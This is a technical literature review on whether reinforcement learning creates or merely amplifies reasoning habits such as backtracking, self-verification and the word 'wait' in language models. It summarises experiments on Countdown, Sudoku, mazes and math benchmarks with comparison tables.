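Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-Zero* that each side is right about a different phase of training. They applied zero-RL to the trillion-parameter Ling-2.5-1T-Base and to a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family. They used the same group size and the same two kinds of reward as R1-Zero.

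Tang and colleagues designed their method to favour rare behaviours. Many reinforcement-learning methods ignore a token in an update once its probability has risen by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before it is ignored, but one at 0.1% can rise only to 0.12%. Tang and colleagues instead keep every token in the update and only cap its weight. They chose this method because, in their account, the tokens that begin step-by-step reasoning are very unlikely in the base model. Unlikely tokens can still appear in samples, so the method assumes that the base model has a weak tendency to produce them.

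The larger model learned faster and scored higher. After 3,600 steps, it scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME and 83.3% on the 2025 AIME. The smaller model scored 71.7% and 63.5% after 5,200 steps.

Early in training, pass@1024 and pass@1 both rose. Then pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues call the early period "discovery", in which the model finds new ways to solve problems, and the later period "sharpening", in which it uses them more reliably. The plateau supports Yue and colleagues' account of later training, but the early rise is evidence that reinforcement learning does more than make easy solutions more frequent.

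But the discovery phase may only strengthen abilities the base model already has. If the chance of solving a problem is 0.01% per attempt, pass@1024 is about 10%. If training raises that chance to 0.5%, pass@1024 is over 99%. On a graph of pass@1024, the problem goes from mostly unsolved to solved, although the model could already solve it before training and has only become 50 times more likely to do so on each attempt. Tang and colleagues themselves describe this phase as unlocking dormant abilities.

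They also report that the trillion-parameter model began to verify its own work without any reward for doing so, whereas the 104-billion-parameter model needed a reward designed for the purpose. The two models belong to the same family and had a similar reward for correct answers. If the difference is real, rewarding correct answers is not enough to produce self-verification even in capable transformers, and scale is one of the factors that determine whether it appears.

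The published evidence for self-verification is a worked example. The question asks how much liquid a horizontal cylindrical tank holds when the liquid is two feet deep. The model calculates the volume, compares it with a general formula, writes "Wait", rechecks an integral and finds that all its methods agree. The answer was already right before this confirmatory recheck, so the example shows verification but no self-correction.

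Other results suggest that some of the extra text served little purpose. Tang and colleagues found that the model's answers kept getting longer even on easy questions that it already answered correctly on its first attempt. In a test on the smaller model, raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but barely increased the reward. A similar effect may have contributed to R1-Zero's longer answers after step 8,200, although its accuracy rose too.

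After the first stage, Tang and colleagues selected the model's shortest correct solutions, had it remove the parts it judged redundant, including repeated verification, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 89.1% to 92.3%. Fine-tuning on selected correct solutions could explain that gain by itself, but the shorter reasoning evidently did not hurt accuracy.

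The comparison doesn't include how often each base model verified its work before training. The trillion-parameter model may already have done so in, say, 5% of its answers and the smaller one in 0.1%. Scale would then have mattered mainly by giving reinforcement learning more checking to build on. If both started at the same low rate, the larger model must have been better at learning to check its work from a reward for correct answers. The difference could also come from chance variation between the two training runs.

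The model calls one of its possible mistakes a "brain fart" and one of its ideas "genius", and Tang and colleagues suspect that this language comes from internet forums in the pretraining data. They say that the model discovered its strategies from scratch, but also that reinforcement learning cannot fundamentally go beyond what pretraining provides.

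## Experiments that add, remove or trace the pretrained habit

To test whether reinforcement learning depends on the base model's habits, researchers have to change those habits and keep the reward the same. Comparing a model before and after training cannot show this. Several groups have run such experiments with small language models, and another has traced the word "wait" through the training histories of larger ones.

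### Same reward, different starting habits

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a correctly formatted one earned a bonus of 0.1.

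Qwen and Llama both started with low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers got much longer and its accuracy rose. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues suspected that the models' habits before training explained the gap. They had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in each answer: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before training, the Qwen model showed all four more often than Llama. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed them more often than the small one but still rarely backtracked, so a larger model does not necessarily backtrack often.

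Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so the researchers next gave Llama the missing behaviours. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that followed prescribed strategies, then briefly fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of them ("priming") before the same reinforcement learning. The primed Llama matched or exceeded the unprimed Qwen, even when the examples contained backtracking but none of the other three behaviours.

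Priming also teaches a model to write longer answers, and the extra length might help by itself. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with empty reasoning or with meaningless placeholder text as long as the real examples. Llama reached only about 30–35%, roughly the same as without priming. Priming with empty reasoning harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the four behaviours.

Examples that ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, provided they showed the same behaviours. A model can learn from a valid check, such as "8 × 35 is 280, which is too high", even if the rest of the search fails. Llama seems to have learned how to search from the examples, and the reward then favoured the searches that succeeded.

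When Llama had learned all four behaviours from the examples, verification and backtracking became more common during reinforcement learning, while subgoal setting and backward chaining became less common. But each of the latter two persisted when the examples had paired it only with backtracking. Whether a habit lasts therefore depends partly on which other habits the model could use instead.

These experiments show that priming with backtracking is enough to help Llama learn this game. Every set of examples with any of the four behaviours included backtracking, so the experiments didn't test whether it is necessary, and verification alone might also have worked.

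Gandhi and colleagues then tried to create the habit without using Countdown. They examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there. From one collection they built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four behaviours and one with very few of them. After further pretraining on the rich set, followed by reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama did about as well as Qwen. The set with few of the behaviours brought little improvement.

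This is their most relevant experiment to the dispute over DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because it changed the pretraining text while keeping the architecture and reward the same. But Llama was partly learning from another model's reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten all the documents as questions, thoughts and answers, and for the rich set its instructions were to make sure that the thoughts contained the target behaviours.

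### Teaching a model to search before rewarding it

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) avoided the uncatalogued habits of pretrained models by training transformers with 17 million parameters from scratch on Countdown, without any human text. One model learned from complete records of a depth-first search, including its dead ends. The other, the direct model, learned only from the steps that led to a solution.

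With the same amount of computation as the backtracking model, the direct model could make many separate attempts, and a program picked out any correct one. With this approach, it beat the backtracking model on Countdown but lost to it in a similar experiment on Sudoku. On Countdown, the backtracking model had copied the search's inefficiencies along with its method. It tended to make many wrong turns on the puzzles where the original search had made many, and making the model larger did not help.

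Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models with reinforcement learning (GRPO), using the same puzzles as before. After this training, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of new puzzles, while the search it had learned from solved only 57%. The set of puzzles it could solve within a given number of mistakes also became less like that of the original search, which suggests that it had found a different way to search.

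The direct model improved mainly at getting the answer right on its first attempt, and solved 42.5% of new puzzles that way. The puzzles it now solved were ones it could already solve at least once in 64 attempts. Its attempts also became less varied, so extra attempts helped less than before. The other model had the same architecture and received the same reward, but it became better at searching. This difference evidently came from the examples the two models had learned from.

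In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much backtracking those examples should contain. They wrote solutions with a fixed number of detours. In each detour, the solution follows a wrong branch, returns to the last valid choice and continues correctly. They fine-tuned three models on these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on new puzzles.

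| Task and model | No backtracks | 1 backtrack | 2 (Countdown) or 5 (Sudoku) | 3 (Countdown) or 10 (Sudoku) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |
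| Sudoku, Llama-3.2-3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

All three models did best on Countdown with one backtrack in the examples, and on Sudoku with five or ten. On Arc-1D, an easier task where the model works out how one row of numbers turns into another, all three did best with no backtracking, at 90.1–94.1%. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the examples. The results fit that conclusion, but they cover only three tasks, which differ in more than difficulty. The smaller Qwen model also scored 0.0% on Sudoku on either side of its best result, which suggests that some of the Sudoku runs were unstable.

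Without any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning failed on Sudoku. The model never solved a puzzle, so there were no correct solutions to reinforce, and the reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for a correctly formatted wrong answer. On Countdown, reinforcement learning alone produced some backtracking, but it was unsystematic. The model often repeated the whole calculation instead of returning to the step that had gone wrong.

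Cai and colleagues also found that training on reasoning with wrong answers was useful preparation for reinforcement learning on most tasks. But when they shuffled the examples so that each question came with the solution to another, reinforcement learning made little progress, even though the examples contained just as many returns to earlier steps. Apparently a model can learn from a failed search, but only if the search relates to the question.

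For similar reasons, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, used a warm start, a preparatory stage before reinforcement learning, when they trained Llama 3.1 models to backtrack. They cautioned that a model fine-tuned on unfamiliar search records may memorise them instead of learning to search. Because the models were prepared for the task, the results give little evidence of what the reward would have produced by itself.

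### Selecting a strategy or improving it

These experiments show that a model's starting habits matter. Reinforcement learning could build on them in at least two ways, by teaching the model when to use each habit or by making the habits more effective. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) call these strategy selection and strategy improvement, and they designed a task to separate the two.

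The task uses arithmetic on 11 numbers with unfamiliar names, so that a pretrained model can't rely on what it already knows. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a series of steps to a known number. In an inversion problem, it knows the steps and the result and has to find the starting number. The model can work forwards through the steps, which suits evaluation problems, or backwards from the result, which suits inversion problems. "Backwards" here refers only to the direction of calculation, not to abandoning an error.

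Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one method or both, using problems with two to five steps. They then trained the copies with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps, rewarding correct answers. The table shows accuracy on the longer problems.

| Methods in the examples | Evaluation, before | Evaluation, after | Inversion, before | Inversion, after |
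|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

The model that knew both methods at first chose between them at random, but within about 40 training steps it learned to use the right one for each type of problem. This selection accounts for most of its gain. The model that knew only the backward method improved because it became much better at the inversion problems that method suits. Neither single-method model discovered the other method, although doing so would have greatly increased its reward.

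Selecting a method to suit each problem can also look like amplifying one method. When 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of the model's solutions came to use the forward method. The model had learned to match methods to problems and was trained mostly on one type, but a count of methods alone would show only that forward reasoning had spread. The researchers suggest that the spread of backtracking in models such as R1 may have a similar cause.

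Gandhi and colleagues' results fit selection well. Llama kept the behaviours that helped with Countdown and dropped those it didn't need. Qin and colleagues' backtracking model is a better example of improvement, since it learned to search more effectively than the program it had copied. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found improvement only when the rewarded problems were harder than those in the examples. Qin and colleagues reused their old puzzles, but the original search had failed on 43% of them, so the model still had something harder to learn.

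The task leaves open whether a reward can create a new strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies, but they studied one small model over at most 1,000 training steps. The small transformer that learned to search trees did progress from random moves to a systematic search. However, it had two advantages that a language model that has never written a correction lacks: a built-in action for going back, and first problems easy enough to solve by luck.

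### Tracing "wait" through 120 models

The experiments so far used habits that researchers had deliberately added. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of a habit in models that other developers had trained. They counted how often 120 models write "wait" when solving mathematics problems, and compared each model with its base model where they could. They treated fewer than one "wait" per 20,000 tokens as near absence.

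| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median occurrences per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Other post-training of a base that writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 zero-RL runs started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Reinforcement learning raised the models' accuracy on 500 competition problems by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of the runs. Kou and colleagues excluded released models whose published accuracy they could not roughly reproduce. Including them would have made the count 22 of 23.

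Two descendants of Qwen2.5-32B show the contrast clearly. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, solved 91.4% of the problems and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned from reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, solved 89.5% and wrote the word 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, or about 7,700 times in the same amount of text. The two models were about equally accurate, so solving the problems did not require the word.

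Kou and colleagues used checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo-3, an open family of models, to find the stage at which "wait" became common. During pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote the word at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training on data that included reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03. Human annotators also judged the word's use to be reflective in 2 of 27 examples from pretraining and 15 of 27 from mid-training. The timing suggests that the mid-training data caused the change, although nobody has retrained the model without the traces to confirm it.

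Checkpoints of the older OLMo 2 could often correct planted errors when experimenters added "Wait,". According to Kou and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model writes the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens by itself, and its fine-tuned versions hardly ever write it. A model can evidently be able to continue from "wait" even if it seldom writes the word.

### The exception

The word "wait" became common in only one of 18 cases, General-Reasoner, a model trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote it once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, over 100 times as often, and mostly to correct itself, as in "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine."

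This shows that zero-RL can turn an extremely rare marker into a regular one, but not that the reward created it. At a rate of one in 434,190 tokens, about one in 430 answers of 1,000 tokens contains the word, and a training run samples many thousands of answers. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, because Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with more scientific, reasoning and synthetic text. They could not establish whether that text contained reasoning traces.

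The result also depends on more than the base model. When Kou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with their own version of GRPO, the rate briefly reached 0.08 per 1,000 tokens and then fell to 0.03. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base, trained with General-Reasoner's recipe, ended at 0.04. These are single runs, so chance may explain some of the difference.

### How the same word can spread or disappear

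If a base model already writes "wait", reinforcement learning can make the word much more common. In the zero-RL version of OLMo-3, the rate rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 and ended at 12.4. In Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, it rose from 4.95 to 6.62. The size of the increase depends on how researchers sample the answers. With less random sampling, the final OLMo-3 model wrote the word 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of its answers reached the length limit.

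But rewarding correct answers does not always make a model write "wait" more often. Kou and colleagues applied their own GRPO recipe to the same OLMo-3 base, without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. After 400 steps, their model wrote "wait" 0.81 times as often as the base, while the developers' version wrote it 1.58 times as often. With a small penalty, the result was unclear. Whether reinforcement learning amplifies an existing habit therefore depends on the training recipe, at least for this word. Kou and colleagues did not identify which part of the recipe makes the difference.

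One experiment tested whether a model taught to write "wait" would keep doing so after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which almost never writes the word, was fine-tuned on 512 correct solutions with sentences that began "Wait,". It then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it did not write it once in 3.1 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

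A preference for shorter answers is not enough to explain why "wait" almost disappeared. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's answers reached the 3,072-token limit and received no reward, so the training favoured shorter answers, and the word might have been lost with the extra text. But it still almost vanished when Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted only finished answers.

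The reward erased this habit but strengthened the backtracking that Gandhi and colleagues had taught, perhaps because the training examples differed. Gandhi and colleagues' examples showed a way of searching that helps with Countdown, while Kou and colleagues chose solutions for their correct answers and a particular opening word. When Kou and colleagues replaced "Wait," with "Next," in the examples, reinforcement learning removed 88% of those openings too. Reinforcement learning plausibly keeps habits that lead to more correct answers and discards those that don't, but the two experiments also used different models, tasks and training methods.

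### Does the word still signal an error?

A word that becomes more common may also lose its meaning. If a model writes "wait" everywhere, it tells a reader nothing about where the errors are. Kou and colleagues expected this to happen in OLMo-3 and devised a test for it:

1. Take the opening steps of a correct solution.
2. Make a copy with one arithmetic error.
3. Have the model continue both versions.
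4. Check whether a revision marker appears within the next two sentences.

A marker after the faulty version is a hit, and one after the correct version is a false alarm. The test combines the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ into two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

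The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about +1 and 16% about −1. A higher $d'$ means the marker better distinguishes errors from correct steps. The criterion $c$ is lower when the model writes the marker more readily overall.

For "wait" alone, the OLMo-3 base model had a hit rate of 47.1% and a false-alarm rate of 19.9%. The corresponding z-scores are −0.07 and −0.85, which give a $d'$ of about 0.77 and a $c$ of 0.46. After reinforcement learning, the hit rate was 73.7% and the false-alarm rate 25.4%, so $d'$ rose to 1.29 and $c$ fell to 0.01. The model wrote "wait" more readily, but also distinguished better between right and wrong steps. Kou and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted any revision marker, with $d'$ rising from 0.57 to 1.09.

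The prediction that the word would lose its link to errors was therefore wrong. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' terms, this looks like improvement as well as selection, because the model became better at detecting errors, which is one part of self-correction. The test used only arithmetic errors that experimenters had planted, and it did not measure whether the model then fixed them.

A single "wait" is still weak evidence of a mistake. If 5% of a model's steps contained an error, about 11% of the steps followed by "wait" would be wrong at the base model's rates, and about 13% at the trained model's rates. In one solution, the trained OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" 36 times, including once in "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which doesn't correct an error.

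The rate of "wait" and the results of the error test changed much less in versions of OLMo-3 that were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning than they did with zero-RL. At 32 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model's $d'$ fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.86.

### Judges that disagree with people

Counting a word does not require a language model to judge which sentences are revisions. Kou and colleagues checked how much such judges can distort the result. A panel of annotators labelled 60 sentences that OLMo-3 had written before or late in zero-RL training, without knowing which version wrote each one. The researchers used these labels to estimate the share of all sentences that revised something, then repeated the estimate with labels from two language models.

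| Who labelled the sentences | Before reinforcement learning | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Revision became much more common according to the human labels but fell by half according to Qwen's, because Qwen labeled many sentences in the base model's text as revisions when people did not. Qwen still agreed reasonably well with the human panel on individual sentences, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge can be fairly accurate overall and still get a trend wrong if it makes more mistakes on one model's text than on another's. The human estimate is also imprecise, with an interval of 4.4% to 36.0% for the later model.

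This is a reason to be cautious about the behaviour counts in other studies, including those Gandhi and colleagues made with GPT-4o-mini. Their main results are more reliable because a program can check whether a Countdown answer is correct.

Kou and colleagues' test of whether "wait" causes a revision was inconclusive, again partly because of problems with the judges. The researchers inserted either "wait" or the neutral word "Next," after correct steps and looked for changes in what followed. The language-model judges reported more revisions after "wait", but they agreed poorly with the human panel. A rule that looked for changed numbers found no difference, but it failed its own accuracy check.

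### Reflection without the word

The main limit of the study is that it tracks the word "wait", and a model can reflect without using it. For example, Zeng and colleagues reported that verification and backtracking rose from almost nothing to about 50% when they trained Mistral-Small-24B with reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues examined the same trained model and found "wait" only seven times in 1.5 million tokens. The few genuine uses came after the final answer rather than during the reasoning.

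Both findings can be true if the model learned to correct itself using different words. Or GPT-4o, which labelled the behaviours for Zeng and colleagues, may have counted things a person would not. Kou and colleagues searched their own runs from Qwen2.5-Math for substitutes such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" and found almost none. They found many sentences beginning with "however", which may or may not introduce a correction. They did not have people label the Mistral model's answers, so the strongest candidate for newly learned reflection is still unconfirmed.

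The study also covers reinforcement learning only on models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics in English. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is about 20 times larger than the largest of these. Its base model already wrote "wait" in some answers, so it probably resembles OLMo-3 more than the Qwen2.5 models that lacked the word. Working out how much the reward amplified the habit would require knowing how often the base model wrote "wait".

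Gandhi and colleagues observed that their Qwen model wrote out its checks early in training, noting for instance that a result was too high. Later it tried one combination after another until it reached the target, without commenting on the failures. It was still abandoning attempts that did not work, but a count of words would miss this change in how it did so.

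## What written backtracking does, and which parts of it reinforcement learning adds

A rise in written backtracking during training doesn't show that a model corrects itself more, because a model can abandon an attempt without noting it, or write that it is reconsidering and then keep its answer. Whether self-correction has increased depends on whether the backtracking improves answers. Attributing an increase to the reward also requires knowing what training changed inside the network.

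### How often a second look changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions to math problems from each of eight reasoning models. They had another language model mark every line that reached a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. They called the text between consecutive candidate answers a reflection, and compared the answers before and after it.

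More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar repetition in three models with 32 billion parameters, on science and general knowledge as well as mathematics. In 84–89% of responses, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but proposed it about five to nine times on average.

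These figures understate how useful reflection is, because most first answers were right and left nothing to correct. A fairer measure comes from another experiment, in which Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning as soon as a small detector model found a candidate answer, and compared the results with those of full responses. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the share of first-answer errors that further reasoning removed, after subtracting any right answers it changed to wrong ones.

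| Problem set | Stopped at first answer | Full response | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

A model that starts at 94.4% on MATH-500 can gain at most 5.6 points, so a gain of three points removes more than half of its errors. But the detector may sometimes have stopped the model at a line that was not really an answer, which would exaggerate the benefit of continuing.

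This method also misses every correction made before the first complete answer. On harder problems, the models took longer to reach a candidate answer and reflected less afterwards. Much of their useful backtracking could have happened before they reached that answer.

### Changes of approach in the middle of a solution

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for points anywhere in a response where the model dropped one approach and took up another. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and saved copies along the way. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free one of them. GPT-4o found a change of approach in 6.31% of more than a million responses, and such changes did not become more common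 with training.

Across all three tasks, 2.57% of the smallest model's responses with a change of approach were correct, compared with 16.44% of those without one. Combining the tasks makes this comparison misleading, because the published rates imply that over 80% of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared responses to the same problem, the difference shrank to about 8 percentage points.

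A model may change approach mainly when its solution is already going badly, as with R1-Zero's reflections, so even that difference does not show that changing approach does harm. The same caveat applies to the finding in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) that, for every model tested, correct responses contained fewer backtracks than incorrect ones. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) also examined when backtracks occurred, using 6,000 responses by Qwen3-8B to AIME problems. Isolated early repairs often occurred in correct responses, while incorrect responses more often contained backtracks that persisted and clustered towards the end.

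The finding that training did not increase these changes also has limits. The models' mathematics scores rose by only 4 to 8 points, so the training may have been too weak to change much else. The labels depended on explicit cues such as "wait", which Qwen2.5 models seldom learn to write through reinforcement learning. The results for DeepSeek-R1 itself are inconsistent, with changes of approach in 4.96% of responses in one analysis and at most 0.25% in another.

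To test reconsideration directly, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran the smallest model a second time with an added instruction to reconsider. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second run corrected 50,574 wrong answers, about 23% of them, and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones, also about 23%. Because the rates were about equal, accuracy rose only because the model had started with more wrong answers than right ones. A model with the same rates that started above about 50% would have lost accuracy. Reconsideration helped more on the 20% of responses in which the model had been least certain of its next tokens, so its uncertainty is some guide to when reconsidering is worthwhile.

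### Suppressing backtracking

If written backtracking corrects errors, preventing it should lower accuracy. The simplest test is to block the words that signal it. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) suppressed words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" and found that responses became shorter with no overall loss of performance. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made eight such words less likely, which saved about 1,000 tokens per response on MATH-500 and left accuracy similar at all five levels of difficulty. But a model may still drop a bad step without using the blocked words.

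Steering, as in the Sokoban experiments, instead changes the network's activations by adding or subtracting a direction associated with a behaviour. *Reflection Steering* (2026) used this technique to cut reasoning tokens by an average of 16.9% across six combinations of model and benchmark. On MATH-500, one Qwen3 model used 21.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.1 points of accuracy. A statistical test supported the conclusion that the true change in accuracy was no larger than one point either way.

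*Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 conference paper, draws the strongest conclusion, that backtracking is not part of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning. In several model families, removing the internal signal behind interruptions such as "Wait" and "Actually" cut backtracking roughly in half on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, without changing how often the models were right.

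However, halving a behaviour is a weak test of whether it matters. Suppose backtracking adds 3 points to a model's accuracy and halving it removes half of that gain, or 1.5 points. At 90% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error of a single score is already 1.3 points, so a test of that size could easily miss the loss. The loss could also be smaller if the remaining backtracks are the most useful ones. The result is therefore compatible with an effect of a few points, like the one Kang and colleagues measured.

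Harder problems may also depend more on backtracking. Cheng and colleagues tested this indirectly by changing how confident a model was. After each proposed answer, they had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings:

$$v_{\text{conf}} = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{high confidence}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{low confidence})$$

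Here $h$ is the network's activation vector at the end of the confidence question. Adding $v_{\text{conf}}$ just after a proposed answer lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or similar by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding a small amount of $v_{\text{conf}}$ after an answer in the middle of a response, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy.

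Making the models more confident from the first token was riskier. Olmo 3 32B's score on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, and the other two models lost 1.7 and 2.5 points. When the steering began only after 5,000 tokens, Olmo scored 79.2%, but the distilled model, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, fell further. With four attempts at each of the 30 problems, Olmo's original loss was six answers out of 120. These results hint that backtracking matters early in hard problems, but they aren't firm evidence.

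*Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives clearer evidence that reflection affects accuracy. Steering models towards reflection raised their accuracy, and steering them away from it lowered it. Suppressing reflection was easier than inducing it, and a plain instruction to reflect worked better than steering.

### The value of a check that finds nothing

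If a model's first answer is right 95% of the time, even a perfect check will confirm it 95% of the time, so a high confirmation rate doesn't show that the check is bad. The share of wrong answers the check catches is more informative, and by that measure the full responses in Kang and colleagues' experiment did reasonably well.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each step of written reasoning affects the final answer. On the MATH problems, more than 30% of the steps written by the large Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 had almost no effect, and some of the steps with little influence were self-checks. But a check that finds no error should leave the answer unchanged, so a self-check with little influence may still have been capable of changing a wrong answer.

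This defence is less convincing when the model proposes the same answer for the fifth or ninth time. If a model misreads a question, it may misread it the same way each time, so repeated checks can catch much less than the same number of independent ones. Training with an accuracy reward and no length penalty does little to discourage these repeated checks. Even a recheck that very rarely helps can raise the expected reward slightly, as long as it seldom makes a correct answer wrong and the response stays within its length limit.

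By contrast, the Sokoban agent solved far fewer levels when researchers erased its stored plans, although this removed the plans themselves as well as any revision of them. In a closer parallel, Taufeeque and colleagues blocked only the signal that a route had failed, on a level that the agent needed to revise its plan to solve.

### Where backtracking helps

In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used mazes to test backtracking in two language models. They fine-tuned the models on 30,000 maze solutions from a solver and then applied reinforcement learning on 12,000 mazes. They placed each model at 2,500 dead ends from which it could reach the goal only by reversing its last move. Reinforcement learning raised the average probability of reversing from 0.7% to 15.4% in Qwen3-8B, and from 6.5% to 16.9% in SmolLM3-3B.

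Wei and Kim's proof predicts this pattern, in which a model learns to go forward by imitating good paths and learns to turn back from reward. The trained models still failed to turn back about five times in six. Backtracking in these mazes is also a move that changes the model's position, whereas "wait" in a mathematical solution changes only the text that follows.

Saha and colleagues also tested recovery in mathematics by inserting a step from another problem into a partial solution and letting the model continue. Models trained by reinforcement learning reached the right answer more often than distilled ones, by 4.2 to 7.4 points in three comparisons and 29.1 points in a fourth. The 29.1-point difference is between two separately trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B, so it does not isolate the effect of adding reinforcement learning. In the two comparisons where the researchers added reinforcement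 learning to the same distilled model, the gains were 5.5 and 4.2 points. Part of these gains may come from better general mathematical ability, and a model can also recover by ignoring the inserted step.

The word "wait" itself has a large effect on recovery when the response definitely contains an error. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted errors in the responses of models without reasoning training and compared how well the models recovered with and without "Wait" appended.

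| Model without reasoning training | No marker | With "Wait" | Corresponding reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |

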